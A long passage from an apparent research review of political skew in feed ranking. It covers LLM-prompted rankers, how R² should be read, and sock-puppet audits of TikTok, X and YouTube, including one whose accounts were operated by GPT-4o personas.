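| April | Left | 17.9% | 26.9% | 1.5 |
| April | Right | 43.4% | 39.2% | 0.9 |
| November | Left | 20.4% | 23.8% | 1.2 |
| November | Centre-left | 20.7% | 21.5% | 1.0 |
| November | Centre | 31.3% | 26.9% | 0.9 |
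| November | Centre-right | 17.2% | 15.0% | 0.9 |
| November | Right | 10.4% | 12.7% | 1.2 |

Both studies found an advantage for the left, though it was smaller with verified authors, but only one found a disadvantage for the right. The April study could hardly have found a U-shape, because only about 2% of its pool was labelled as near the centre. Authors without a label lost 5 points in that study, and many of them may have been moderates or people who seldom post about politics. The two pools also differed greatly, so verification may not explain the whole change.

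The November result depends on what else is in the prompt. Adding likes, follower counts and the survey answers roughly doubled the left's advantage, to 8.2 points, and shrank the right's to 1.0. Posts by self-described Republicans went from a gain of 1.3 points to a loss of 2.5. A prompted ranker on a real platform would probably have engagement figures, so its users may not see the U-shape.

### Why hiding the author doesn't help

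Concealing who wrote each post is not enough to make a prompted ranker fair. The skew appeared even in the text-only condition, where the model could not see who the authors were. It arises because different people write different things.

Age is the clearest example of how favouring a topic can favour some authors over others. In the November pool, 15.3% of posts by authors aged 18 to 24 were about news and social concerns, compared with 48.7% of posts by those aged 65 and over. With the bare prompt, the share of news posts was 27.6 percentage points higher among selected posts than among rejected ones. A news post therefore had about a 17% chance of selection, and any other post about 6%. If selection depended only on topic, a post by an author aged 65 or over would have an 11.5% chance of being selected and one by an author aged 18 to 24 a 7.9% chance, even though the model is not given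 their ages.

Topic, length, tone and style explain only part of the models' preferences. When the researchers controlled for them, the significant associations between author characteristics and selection shrank by a median of 33%, and about a third were no longer significant. The right's advantage was among these, so it seems to come from what right-leaning people write about and how they write it. The left's advantage remained for all three models. Something else in the text must explain it, but the November study doesn't identify what.

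The models may also infer an author's identity from the writing. When the researchers asked Claude to identify authors' ideology from single posts, it was right 35% of the time, barely better than the 31% it would have scored by always answering "centre". The other two models refused most such questions. This makes it unlikely that the models work out an author's politics and then favour posts on that basis, but a model can use information that it doesn't report when asked.

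Once the models had the likes and follower counts, adding the survey answers to the prompt changed their selections little, and engagement figures had more effect. With text alone, the picked posts came from accounts with about 57,000 followers on average, compared with 6,300 for the rejected posts, though a few very large accounts explain much of that gap. When the models could also see likes and reposts, the average for picked posts rose to about 116,000. Using likes and reposts to rank posts carries the results of earlier rankings into the next one.

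The finding about disclosed identity may not apply to publishers. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* tested twelve models from six providers on tasks that included news recommendation. Several models strongly favoured particular sources, sometimes enough to outweigh the content, and continued to do so when told not to. *Auditing LLM Editorial Bias in News Media Exposure* (2025) examined which outlets models select on 24 topics and found that the models spread exposure less evenly than Google News does. Removing an outlet's name from a post could therefore change its ranking even if removing the author's age would not.

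### How small is an R² of 0.01?

Both studies summarise their results with R², the share of variation in post selection that a characteristic accounts for. R² can't get very large when a model picks only ten posts out of a hundred, so a small value doesn't necessarily mean a negligible effect. In the April study, R² was 0.013 for political leaning and 0.017 for toxicity. In the November study, it was 0.044 for topic, 0.029 for text length and 0.004 for ideology.

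For a trait that a post either has or lacks, the calculation is

R² = (difference in pick rates)² × q(1 − q) ÷ p(1 − p)

where q is the share of posts with the trait and p is the share of posts picked. Suppose half the posts have the trait and the model picks 10%. If posts with the trait have a 13% chance of selection and the others 7%, R² is 0.06² × 0.25 ÷ 0.09 = 0.01. If the model picked only posts with the trait, and never any other, R² would still be just 0.11.

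An R² of 0.01 can mean that half of the authors get 65% of the places and the other half get 35%. An R² that low is useless for predicting whether a particular post will be picked, and an individual author might never notice the skew. But if a million people each saw 100 posts a day from such a ranker, the favoured half would receive 65 million daily impressions and the other half 35 million. The skew is most worrying when a platform uses one model and one prompt for everybody, because it then favours the same authors in every feed. If it favoured different authors for different users, much of it would cancel out across the platform, though not for each user.

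The R² values from the two studies aren't directly comparable. For scores such as polarization and toxicity, the April study used a conversion that assumes equal numbers of picked and unpicked posts, while the November study used one that accounts for the actual split of 10 to 90. The polarization score had the highest R² in the April study, 0.055, but the November formula would reduce it to about 0.02. That is close to the April R² for topic, 0.023, as one would expect if the polarization score and topic were measuring much the same thing.

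### Personalized choices and newer models

Neither study personalized anything, whereas a real prompted ranker would know something about the reader, which could strengthen or cancel the general preferences. Pagan and colleagues queried their models between December 2025 and January 2026, so the models are getting old. GPT-4o Mini is a small, cheap model, but that may make it more like what a live feed would use, since a platform has to rank posts for millions of people. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) describes a system that interviews people and builds feeds with OpenAI's GPT-5, but rating the posts took several minutes, which is much too slow for a live feed.

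*LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems* (Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) tested personalized ranking with newer models. Automated accounts had replayed the real YouTube viewing histories of US adults and recorded the 30 videos YouTube recommended at each step. The researchers gave a language model summaries of the last ten videos watched and of the 30 candidates, and asked it to reorder the candidates to suit the viewer. They used GPT-4o Mini, OpenAI's more capable GPT-5.6 Sol, and Qwen3.8, whose weights are public. The main analysis covers viewers with right-leaning histories, because the data held too few left-leaning ones.

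Each score is how often a video of a given kind ranked above a video of any other kind, so 0.5 means no preference. YouTube's own order scored 0.50 for videos that shared the viewer's political lean, and the language models scored between 0.59 and 0.71. For conspiratorial or extreme videos, YouTube scored 0.48, GPT-4o Mini 0.61, Qwen3.8 0.62 and Sol 0.50. Capability alone doesn't explain Sol's lower score, since Qwen3.8 is also a current model. Sol also declined 590 of 600 requests in a related test that told it to favour partisan content, which suggests that OpenAI had trained it to be cautious about such requests.

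Language models may not be the main cause of the effect. The researchers also ranked the videos simply by how similar their text was to the viewing history, with no prompt. This method scored 0.68 for conspiratorial or extreme videos, higher than any of the language models. Any ranker that favours videos similar to those a person has watched will surface conspiratorial or extreme videos for someone who has already watched them.

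Labelling errors make these figures less reliable. GPT-4o Mini labelled all the videos, and human judges disagreed with its label on 38% of those it flagged as conspiratorial or extreme. The judges also agreed only moderately with each other. A model that both labels and ranks the videos could make the same mistake in both tasks, although that can't explain the result for Qwen3.8, which labelled none of them.

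### Giving the model a goal

When Ghasemian and colleagues added an instruction to broaden the range of views and demote conspiratorial or extreme videos, the scores for those videos fell to 0.43 for GPT-4o Mini, 0.24 for Sol and 0.29 for Qwen3.8, all below YouTube's 0.48. The models' rankings lost much of their gain in relevance to the viewer, but were still as relevant as YouTube's own order or slightly more so. This result is encouraging because a few sentences in a prompt did what would otherwise require a new ranking system, though a different prompt could promote the same videos.

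Other projects use language models to label posts and then rank by the labels. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, one ranker used GPT-4o to find posts in which liberals or conservatives take unexpected positions. Another asked a model whether average Republicans and average Democrats would both find a post valuable. Across the project's five rankers, hostility between the parties fell slightly, by 0.027 standard deviations. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) lets people choose the human values they want their X feed to reflect, and a model labels the values that each post expresses. The quality of the ranking in both projects depends on how well the model judges what Republicans value or what a post expresses.

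The model can also influence the goal itself. During the interviews for *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, participants frequently repeated topics and examples that GPT-5 had suggested, and some pasted them into their answers. A feed built from those answers may partly reflect what GPT-5 happened to suggest.

### Sexual and manipulative posts

No one appears to have published a direct test of whether language models favour sexual posts when asked to choose. The two studies by Pagan and colleagues measured toxicity, but a post can be sexual without being insulting. The same commercial models selected or avoided toxic posts depending on the prompt. Sexual posts might show the same pattern if a model has learned to associate them with engagement, so it is not safe to assume that commercial models avoid them.

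There seems to be no direct test for manipulative posts either. The conspiratorial and extreme videos in the YouTube experiment come closest, but many people who post conspiracy theories believe them, and much manipulation, such as fake giveaways, is not political.

*Re-ranking Using Large Language Models for Mitigating Exposure to Harmful Content* (2025) tests whether language models can demote harmful posts when asked to, and reports that openly available models do this about as well as proprietary ones. It also warns that the models could demote minority or controversial opinions along with the harmful posts. An auditor would also need to know how a model ranks harmful posts when the prompt mentions only engagement. The design of the April study would suit that question if someone added reliably labelled sexual and manipulative posts to the pool.

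## How do sock-puppet audits work, and what have they found?

In a sock-puppet audit, the auditor opens many accounts, keeps them as alike as possible except for the trait being tested, and compares their feeds. Outsiders can do this even though they cannot query the full version of Phoenix or TikTok's ranker to test it on a batch of posts. The method requires neither the platform's permission nor anyone's private data. Much of the published evidence on political amplification during elections comes from these audits.

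### From a factory-reset phone to a labelled feed

The 27-week audit of TikTok by Ibrahim and colleagues before the 2024 US election is a good example of each step. Every week the researchers opened 21 new accounts on 21 phones. They gave each account a common American name and an age between 22 and 24 (audits of what teenagers see set a lower age). TikTok can infer a phone's location from its GPS and IP address, so the researchers faked both before installing the app. This placed the accounts in New York, Texas or Georgia, which they chose as a Democratic, a Republican and a swing state.

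Next, the researchers trained TikTok's recommendations for each partisan account. They collected 54 partisan channels and matched Democratic with Republican ones that had similar numbers of followers and likes. Each partisan account then watched up to 50 recent videos from each of eight channels on its side, for one minute per video, a total of almost seven hours. Three accounts a week, all in Georgia, skipped this training and served as neutral users.

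After a day's pause, the accounts spent six days on the For You page, TikTok's recommended feed. They watched ten videos an hour for up to ten seconds each, and the researchers recorded every video. Because all the accounts behaved identically at this stage, later differences between their feeds can't come from one group watching more than the other.

Auditors train accounts differently on a platform built around following. On X, they usually have each account follow a list of people and outlets and then take no further action, although some newer audits let an AI agent operate the account.

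Many sock-puppet accounts fail during an audit. Of 567 runs on TikTok, only 323 were usable, because TikTok suspended some accounts and others lost their internet connection. *Auditing TikTok's Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives*, the team's description of the project, reports losing weeks of data from Texas when the phones went offline and nobody was available to fix them. Such losses can bias an audit if the platform catches one party's puppets sooner, since a feed changes as an account ages. The researchers therefore paired Democratic and Republican accounts from the same state and week and kept the same number of videos from each. They dropped pairs with fewer than 150 videos per account, although their registered plan had set the minimum at 500.

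To compare the groups, the researchers labeled the videos by running each available transcript through three language models. The models classified whether the video was political, whether it concerned the election, and whether it was for or against either party. The researchers counted a video as Republican-aligned if it supported Republicans or attacked Democrats, and as Democratic-aligned if it supported Democrats or attacked Republicans.

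### A Republican skew on TikTok

Both groups of partisan accounts mostly saw content from their own side, and increasingly so as the election approached. Ibrahim and colleagues report that the share of political videos from an account's own side was about 11.8 percentage points higher for Republican accounts than for Democratic accounts (the abstract gives 11.5), while the share from the opposing side was about 7.5 points higher for Democratic accounts. Of the partisan videos shown to Democratic accounts, about 17% came from the other side, roughly twice the share for Republican accounts (about 8%).

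Nearly all of that gap came from videos attacking the account's own party. Anti-Democratic videos made up 14.2% of what Democratic accounts saw, while anti-Republican videos made up 5.8% of what Republican accounts saw. Videos praising the other party were rare in both groups, at 2.9% and 2.3%. In the earlier version of the study, Ibrahim and colleagues looked at individual channels and found that 27% of the showings of Donald Trump's videos went to Democratic accounts, while 15% of Kamala Harris's went to Republican ones.

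Popularity could explain this skew, so the researchers compared it with the skew in random samples weighted by likes and similar measures. They built 48 sampling models (39 according to the methods section), each drawing on the videos that the accounts had seen up to a given week. For each sample, they subtracted the Democratic-aligned share from the Republican-aligned share. The observed skew on this measure was about 0.2, roughly the sum of the two gaps above. Every model gave a much smaller figure, and many leaned Democratic.

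The comparison rules out publicly visible popularity as the explanation, but it has two weaknesses. The pool held only videos that TikTok had already recommended, so it can't show what was available on the platform. The models also treated all viewers alike, whereas TikTok's ranker responds to each person and has data that outsiders lack, above all on how long people watch. If Democrats tend to watch attacks on Democrats to the end, perhaps in irritation, a ranker trained on viewing time would show more of these videos to accounts that look Democratic, even without a rule about party.

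The researchers looked for evidence of this in the comments and found none. Republican-aligned comments made up 12.9% of those under Democratic-aligned videos, and Democratic-aligned comments made up 8.5% of those under Republican-aligned ones. That difference could be due to chance, and it is the opposite of what this explanation predicts. However, people who watch in irritation don't necessarily comment. The researchers also calculated that a hidden signal would have to be 9.4 times as large as the Republican advantage in a combined measure of engagement to explain the result. That is still a demanding requirement, but much less so than the 98-fold figure for likes alone.

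Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of training channels could have contributed to the result. Eight of the 12 Democratic channels belonged to officeholders, while the Republican channels more often belonged to independent creators. TikTok may treat someone who watches a senator's official clips differently from someone who watches a combative commentator, regardless of party. The Republican training set also contained somewhat more attacks on the other side, although the researchers found that the share of attacks in an account's training did not predict the attacks it later received.

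In 2023 the same team found a left-leaning skew in YouTube's US recommendations, so its methods don't seem to produce a Republican skew automatically. An independent repetition on TikTok would be more convincing. *Exposure to news and political content on TikTok* (Ge, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) ran about 200 puppets during the same election, but it examined a different question, how the feed responds to an interest in news and politics. Nobody can now repeat the original audit under the same conditions. TikTok stepped up its detection of automated accounts after 11 November 2024, which ended the data collection.

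### Three audits of X, two of them out of date

The earliest of the three audits gives the cleanest comparison of a ranked feed with a chronological one. Duskin, Schafer and colleagues (2026) ran it during the US midterm elections of November 2022 and reported it in *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter’s Content Recommender on Partisan Skew*. They started 20 accounts, each following one Senate candidate, and let the accounts add about a dozen follows a day. Half the accounts followed people whom their existing contacts had retweeted, and half followed Twitter's suggestions. Twice a day, the researchers recorded the first 50 posts in each account's ranked feed and the first 50 in its chronological feed. Eighteen accounts produced complete data, totaling 90,544 posts.

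On a scale from −1 (left) to 1 (right), the average author in the ranked feed was further right than in the chronological feed, by 0.12 for left-leaning accounts, 0.11 for neutral accounts and 0.08 for right-leaning ones. Whom an account followed had a much larger effect, since the chronological feeds of left-leaning and right-leaning accounts were 1.54 apart. The shift for left-leaning accounts may not mean they saw more right-wing posts, because their ranked feeds contained less election content (25% of posts, down from 31%), and replacing a left-wing author with an apolitical one moves the average right, toward zero.

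The same audit has some of the best evidence on misleading political content. Right-leaning accounts were shown at least one false or unsupported election rumour in 28% of sessions on the ranked feed, compared with 14% on the chronological feed. In the neutral accounts' feeds, ranking cut the number of links to unreliable websites from 496 to 250. But it cut the total number of links even more, from 4,708 to 1,237, so the unreliable share roughly doubled. A platform could therefore truthfully report that ranking halved exposure to unreliable sites, even though the remaining links were about twice as likely to be unreliable.

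Ye and colleagues studied out-of-network posts on X by running 120 accounts, 30 in each of four groups, from 2 October to 19 November 2024. They collected 9.79 million posts. The left-leaning and right-leaning accounts each followed ten news outlets, most of them only moderately partisan, and four leading figures or bodies from their party. The other two groups were balanced accounts, which supplied the baseline, and neutral accounts, which followed nobody.

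The researchers measured how often each author appeared per 1,000 posts, giving more weight to posts near the top of the feed. They then compared a partisan group with the balanced group:

amplification = (exposure in partisan group + 1) ÷ (exposure in balanced group + 1) − 1

Adding 1 to both figures prevents an author who rarely appears from producing an enormous ratio, but it also shrinks real differences. If a commentator's exposure doubles from 1 per 1,000 to 2 per 1,000, the formula gives an increase of only 50%. The weights are also questionable, because they assume that the top fifth of a feed gets 70% of the attention. That figure comes from how views are spread across a creator's videos on TikTok and YouTube, which has little to do with how far people scroll.

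The direction of the results is still clear. Accounts with balanced follows received a roughly even mix, while those with partisan follows received more from commentators on their own side and less from the other side. The most popular partisan voices gained more than 50% in exposure. Among the authors who gained exposure, the average gain was 37% in the left-leaning group and 30% in the right-leaning one. For left-leaning accounts, Elon Musk's exposure fell more than any other author's.

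The neutral accounts, by contrast, were shown more right-leaning authors than left-leaning ones. Among the 20 authors they saw most, right-leaning authors had 30.2% of the exposure and left-leaning authors 12.9%, a ratio of 2.3. Among the top 100, the figures were 31.4% and 20.8%, a ratio of 1.5. The lean is therefore concentrated among a few very prominent accounts. The audit did not compare this with what popularity alone would produce, so the lean could come from a ranker that prefers right-leaning authors or from one that shows new users whoever is already popular on X.

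Neither of these audits tested Phoenix, the ranker X uses now. Duskin and colleagues collected their data before most of the changes that followed Musk's purchase of Twitter, and the 2024 audit came a year before the date Musk gives for the switch to a "purely AI" feed. Their results are a useful baseline for later audits, but they aren't evidence about Phoenix.

The most recent audit, *Comparing Algorithmic Curation Across Social Media Platforms Using Sock Puppet Agents* (Caki, 2026), is a master's-level study from the University of Padua. It ran left-leaning, right-leaning and neutral accounts on X, Bluesky and Truth Social between December 2025 and May 2026 and collected 350,327 posts. For accounts that gave no sign of their interests, 20.7% of the feed was political on X, 35.5% on Bluesky and 78.5% on Truth Social. X's feed started right of centre and changed the most in response to an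 account's behaviour or profile. A left-leaning account's feed there moved by more than one full category of political leaning. Bluesky's feed leaned strongly left and barely changed in response to the account, while Truth Social's leaned right for all accounts.

These differences between platforms don't show that their rankers differ. Truth Social's users post mostly about politics and mostly from the right, so almost any way of ordering their posts would give a political, right-leaning feed. Caki similarly notes that the pattern fits people choosing platforms that match their views. The finding about X is more informative because the same platform gave different accounts very different feeds. The right-of-centre start agrees with the 2024 audit, but the two audits used different accounts and labels, so this doesn't show that the new ranker behaves like the old one. X has also changed its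 weights several times since May.

| Audit | Platform and period | Accounts | Comparison | Tested X's present ranker? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duskin and colleagues | Twitter, November 2022 | 18 | Ranked and chronological feeds of the same account | No |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | TikTok, April to November 2024 | 323 usable runs | Democratic and Republican training | Not about X |
| Ye and colleagues | X, October to November 2024 | 120 | Partisan and balanced follows | No |
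| Caki | X, Bluesky and Truth Social, December 2025 to May 2026 | Left, right and neutral profiles on each | Profiles and platforms | Yes, in an early version |

### How many accounts does an audit need?

Audits tend to advertise the number of posts they collected, but the number of accounts usually matters more. Suppose an auditor wants to detect a rise in political posts from 20% of the feed in one group to 22% in another. The usual standard is 80% power at the 5% level. This means that the audit would detect a real rise of that size four times out of five, and would report a difference one time in twenty if there were none. If every post were an independent draw, the number needed in each group would be

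n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two shares. The figures 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% level and 80% power. With 20% and 22%, the calculation is 7.85 × (0.160 + 0.172) ÷ 0.0004, or about 6,500 posts per group. A single account could collect that many in a few days.

But posts in one feed are not independent. If a ranker has decided that an account likes politics, the account's next hundred posts will all reflect that decision. Statisticians describe this with the within-account correlation, written ρ, which is 0 if posts from the same account are no more alike than posts from different accounts and 1 if they are all the same. With m posts per account, the required number of posts grows by a factor of

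1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With 100 posts per account and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 10.9. The audit needs about 71,000 posts per group, or about 710 accounts, and collecting more posts from each account would hardly reduce the number of accounts needed.

| Posts per account | Accounts per group if ρ = 0.1 | Accounts per group if ρ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 710 | 130 |
| 1,000 | 660 | 70 |

With a correlation of 0.1, an audit needs at least about 650 accounts, however much each one scrolls. With 30 accounts per group, the size that Ye and colleagues used, the smallest rise it could reliably detect would be from 20% to about 30%. With a correlation of 0.01, it could detect a rise to about 23%. Puppets set up in the same way probably have a lower correlation than real users do, so the smaller requirement may be realistic for many audits. Auditors could settle this by calculating the correlation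 from their own data and reporting it.

Comparing two feeds from the same account requires far fewer accounts, because the account's peculiarities affect both feeds and largely cancel out. This let Duskin and colleagues detect small shifts with 18 accounts. However, only five of those accounts were left-leaning and five right-leaning. Their statistical model allows each account its own starting level but apparently assumes that ranking affects every account in a group equally. If the effect varies between accounts, the true uncertainty is larger than reported.

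Recommendations from the same week also tend to resemble each other. When a candidate withdraws or somebody fires at a rally, every puppet's feed fills with the same story, so running more puppets that week adds little information. The TikTok audit's 27-week duration is therefore a greater strength than its 284,093 recommended videos. Ibrahim and colleagues allowed for similarity within accounts and within weeks in their main regressions, but some of their simpler tests treat every recommendation as independent. The tiny p-values from those tests overstate the evidence, though the gap they found between 14.2% and 5.8% is unlikely to be chance.

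### When the party label is wrong

Using more accounts in an audit cannot correct labelling errors. Suppose TikTok treats the parties identically, so that every partisan account gets 80% of its political videos from its own side and 20% from the other. Suppose also that the labeller mislabels one in ten Democratic-aligned videos as Republican-aligned and makes no errors in the other direction.

| | True share from own side | Measured share from own side | Measured share from other side |
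|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic accounts | 80% | 72% | 28% |
| Republican accounts | 80% | 82% | 18% |

The audit would report that Republican accounts get 10 points more from their own side and Democratic accounts 10 points more from the opposing side. The labeller's errors alone would produce this skew, which is about as large as the one on TikTok. If the labeller made the same proportion of mistakes in both directions, the errors would cancel out in this example and the audit would correctly find no skew. A reader therefore needs to know how often the labeller mistakes each side for the other, not just its overall accuracy.

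Many Democratic creators play clips of Trump in order to mock them, and a model that reads only the transcript may mistake such a clip for support. This error would mostly turn anti-Republican videos into pro-Republican ones, but pro-Republican videos were rare in the Democratic accounts' feeds, so the error was probably uncommon there. Three political science students also labelled 500 transcripts for comparison, and students watched 4,000 videos that had no transcript. Among the political videos in that second group, the balance between the parties did not differ significantly from the balance the models had found in the transcripts. This is reassuring, although videos without transcripts were less often political, so the check rests on fewer than 4,000 partisan videos.

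The definition of "Republican-aligned" may be a bigger problem than the models' accuracy. The scheme would label a video attacking Joe Biden from the left over the war in Gaza as anti-Democratic and count it as Republican-aligned, even though a ranker might show it to left-leaning viewers. In the earlier version of the study, Ibrahim and colleagues report that 56.9% of the partisan videos about Gaza shown to Democratic accounts counted as coming from the opposing side. Some of that must be criticism from the left, but the five labels don't distinguish it from criticism from the right. Criticism from the left probably explains only part of the skew, because immigration and crime also had high shares of opposing videos and it is a less plausible explanation there. Relabelling the anti-Democratic videos by where the criticism comes from would show how much it explains, and the researchers have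 published their data.

Two of the three audits of X labelled the partisanship of each post's author instead of the post itself. Ye and colleagues used public affiliations, and Duskin and colleagues used the accounts that each author retweeted. Author labels are more stable, but a conservative commentator's holiday photographs then count as right-leaning exposure. Caki had a language model read the posts and also used bias ratings of the news sites they linked to. Site ratings cover only posts with links, so a ranker that suppresses links will change which posts get a label.

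People can disagree even on the simpler question of whether a post concerns an election. Duskin and colleagues had two people label 200 tweets. The two agreed on 89% of them, and the automatic labels matched one person's on 90% and the other's on 84%. An auditor trying to detect a rise of two percentage points has to be sure that such disagreements are equally common in both feeds.

### From a skew to its cause

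A sock-puppet audit is an experiment on accounts, so it can provide strong evidence of what causes their feeds to differ. The TikTok accounts differed systematically only in what they had watched during training, so the training caused the difference between their feeds. The audit is weaker evidence for the claim that attracts attention, that the ranker treats the two parties unequally, because nobody assigned the parties' videos at random. Republican and Democratic videos differ in who makes them, how they are made and who watches them. Any of these differences could produce unequal results even if the ranker has no information about party.

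The 2025 version of the study by Ibrahim and colleagues describes "a significant Republican bias in TikTok's recommendation algorithm". The later version in Nature is more careful. It calls the same result a skew and adds that the data can't determine whether it comes from the ranker's rules, the supply of videos or something else. The later wording is right, but the finding is still important because, whatever the reason, Democratic-leaning newcomers saw many more attacks on their own side than Republican-leaning newcomers did.

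The 2022 Twitter audit comes closer to isolating the ranker's effect, because it compared a ranked feed and a chronological feed from the same account at the same time. But half of its accounts had chosen whom to follow from Twitter's suggestions, so any lean in those suggestions would also appear in the chronological feeds, and the comparison would miss it.

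## How well do sock puppets stand in for real users?

A puppet audit can compare two feeds accurately, but few people may see feeds like those. A typical puppet is a few days old, follows a short list of accounts or watches videos on one subject, and reacts to every post by the same rule. The ranker has far more data on somebody who joined years ago and follows old friends as well as politicians. Meßmer and Degeling (2023), in *Auditing Recommender Systems*, point out that even well-trained puppets differ from people, because auditors have to make assumptions about how people behave.

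How well sock puppets stand in for real users depends on the claim being tested. *From institutional journalism to political extremes* (2026) describes more than 12,000 YouTube sessions from the 2022 French presidential campaign. Each began with no viewing history, and autoplay chose four of its five videos. That design suits a study of what YouTube recommends to new viewers, but most viewers have used YouTube before. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026), an audit of the controls TikTok gives its users, simulated only watching, skipping and pressing "Not Interested". Its researchers decline to claim that real users would see effects of the same size.

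Some auditors check whether their puppets' training worked. *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026) checked whether TikTok recommended videos that matched each account's intended politics, retrained the accounts that failed, and excluded any that failed again. Because this keeps only the accounts that TikTok sorted correctly, the results probably overstate how well TikTok personalizes for the average user.

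### Too few follows, too little scrolling

*Auditing the audits* measures the effects of two assumptions auditors make. The researchers used a browser extension to collect 16.7 million views of Twitter posts from volunteers, and trained a model to predict which posts people would like or repost. They then built ranked and chronological feeds for 6,363 real French accounts, varying how many accounts each user followed and how far they scrolled. The table shows the median age of the posts in each feed.

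| Simulated users | Chronological feed | Ranked feed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow 10 to 100 accounts | 2.8 hours | 4.8 hours | 2.0 hours |
| Follow as many accounts as real users do | 0.8 hours | 4.5 hours | 3.7 hours |
| Read 10 posts per session | 0.4 hours | 4.5 hours | 4.1 hours |
| Read 50 posts per session | 1.1 hours | 4.5 hours | 3.4 hours |

An account that follows few others gives the ranker little to choose from, so an audit would find only about half of the real gap. (One sentence in the paper states the reverse, but its figures and discussion support an underestimate.) But very short sessions exaggerate the gap, because the top of a chronological feed holds only the newest posts.

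Three-quarters of Twitter users followed more than 150 accounts, and the volunteers' median session was 30 posts. The partisan puppets that Ye and colleagues ran on X in 2024 followed 14 accounts each. That audit compared groups of puppets instead of two feeds, so the table can't be used to correct its figures. Results for political content may also differ from those for the age of posts, and the simulation excluded out-of-network posts and any learning from earlier sessions.

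An audit's results also depend on which users the puppets imitate. Across all simulated users, posts by far-right members of parliament appeared 69.6% more often in the ranked feeds than in the chronological ones. But simulated far-left users saw 42.2% more posts from Communist members and 30.8% fewer from the centrist governing party. An auditor who runs equal numbers of left-wing and right-wing puppets may therefore get a different overall result from one whose puppets match the platform's actual users.

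### Replaying what real people watched

Researchers can also make a puppet realistic by having it repeat a real person's behaviour. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues did this in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2023; published in PNAS in 2024), using the browsing records of a representative US panel. They selected 125 viewing histories, about three-quarters of them dominated by far-right channels, and assigned four bots to each.

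All four bots first watched the same 60 videos that the person had watched, so YouTube had the same information about each of them. One bot then continued with the person's next 60 videos. The others followed simple rules: one always took the top video in the sidebar, one took a random sidebar video, and one took a random video from the homepage. The researchers then calculated

user preference = (partisanship of the person's own path) − (partisanship of the rule-following path)

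A positive value means that the person watched more partisan videos than someone who accepted YouTube's suggestions. The value was positive for all three rules. It was small for centrist viewers and grew with the amount of far-right content a person watched. Earlier puppet audits had found that blindly following YouTube's recommendations led to partisan videos, but they didn't compare this with what real viewers watched. If real viewers with the same history chose a larger number of partisan videos than the puppets were shown, those audits overstated how much YouTube was to blame for what partisans watched.

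I would not go as far as the paper's conclusion that viewing mostly reflects individual preferences.

The people in the panel chose videos while YouTube was recommending them, so earlier recommendations may account for part of what the formula counts as preference. The experiment shows that accepting every suggestion would have led to milder viewing, but not what these people would have watched without a recommender. The bots also went through months of viewing in two or three days, and the results describe YouTube in early 2023.

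A second experiment tested how much the length of a bot's watch history matters. Bots watched either 30 or 120 videos from a far-right viewer's history and then switched to a centrist's. With either history, far-right videos had almost vanished from the sidebar after 30 to 40 centrist videos. The homepage adjusted more slowly, especially after the longer history. A bot with a short history may therefore be a fair stand-in for a long-time viewer in the sidebar but a poor one on the homepage, which is more like a social media feed.

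### Puppets and people on Twitter

Auditors can also compare puppets' feeds with real users' feeds from about the same time. Two Twitter datasets nearly allow this. Duskin and colleagues ran their puppets in November 2022, and Milli and colleagues collected the feeds of 806 real users three months later. In *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025), Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues reanalysed the real users' feeds and found that right-leaning accounts gained more visibility from ranking than left-leaning ones did, whether the users were Democrats, Republicans or independents.

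The puppets' ranked feeds had shifted the same way in all three political groups, so puppets and real users agree on the direction of the skew. The sizes aren't comparable, because one study averaged the politics of authors and the other counted how many people saw each account. In the real users' feeds, the right's advantage disappeared once the researchers controlled for posting style, verification and attention from Elon Musk, which suggests that these factors, rather than party itself, explain the skew.

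### An AI agent plays the user

Morosini and colleagues made the most ambitious attempt to replace the script. They wrote 14 personas from census data and the Pew Research Center's categories of American voters, such as "Faith and Flag Conservatives" and "Progressive Left". They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a persona and one post at a time, and it chose whether to like the post, follow its author, open the replies or ignore it. Between 5 and 28 November 2024, each account had eight sessions a day on X, half on the ranked feed and half on the chronological one.

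The design separates how a user behaves from what the platform can see about that user. An ordinary audit might compare a young progressive with an old conservative, who differ in both. Here every persona had 80 planned accounts with the same instructions to GPT-4o, split at random into four groups of 20. One group was the baseline. In each of the others, the researchers changed one thing visible to X: the location of the internet address, the date of birth, or the gender suggested by the display name. The quantity they estimate is

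Δ = E[Y | signal s₁, behaviour π] − E[Y | signal s₀, behaviour π]

Y is an outcome such as the share of toxic posts, E is its average, and π is the rule the account follows. If s₁ is a declared age of 55 and s₀ a declared age of 25, Δ is the effect of declaring the older age to X while following the same rule.

The study's reported total of 1,120 agents includes 294 whose accounts failed verification when the researchers tried to create them. The other 826 were active for a median of 12 days and together recorded more than 200,000 exposures to posts. For each kind of content, the table shows how much larger or smaller its share was in the ranked feed than in the chronological one.

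| Content | Share of chronological feed | Change, all accounts | Change, left-leaning personas | Change, right-leaning personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 38.0% | +14.2% | +18.1% | +8.7% |
| Right-leaning | 14.9% | +23.3% | +22.3% | +24.5% |
| Left-leaning | 6.5% | −6.1% (not significant) | −1.4% (not significant) | −17.0% |
| Toxic | 3.9% | +39.2% | +80.3% | −4.0% (not significant) |
| Polarizing | 14.0% | +32.3% | +36.9% | +25.8% |

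X amplified right-leaning posts about equally for left- and right-leaning personas, which a ranker that only gave people what they agree with would not do. Real users' feeds had the same pattern in 2023. But X amplified toxic posts only for left-leaning personas.

Using chronological feeds as the baseline may understate the right's advantage. Those feeds held more than twice as much right-leaning as left-leaning content, although eight of the 14 personas were on the left. The personas chose whom to follow from the platform's suggestions, as did half the accounts in the 2022 Twitter audit, so the 23.3% figure excludes any political lean in those suggestions.

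### Why the average effect of age, gender and place was near zero

Changing the signals X could see had little effect on average. Of the 18 average effects (three signals on each of six outcomes), two were significant at the 5% level. An older declared age added 0.8 percentage points to the gap in toxic content between the two feeds, and a more urban location took 1.6 points off the gap in polarizing content. Neither was significant after correcting for the number of tests.

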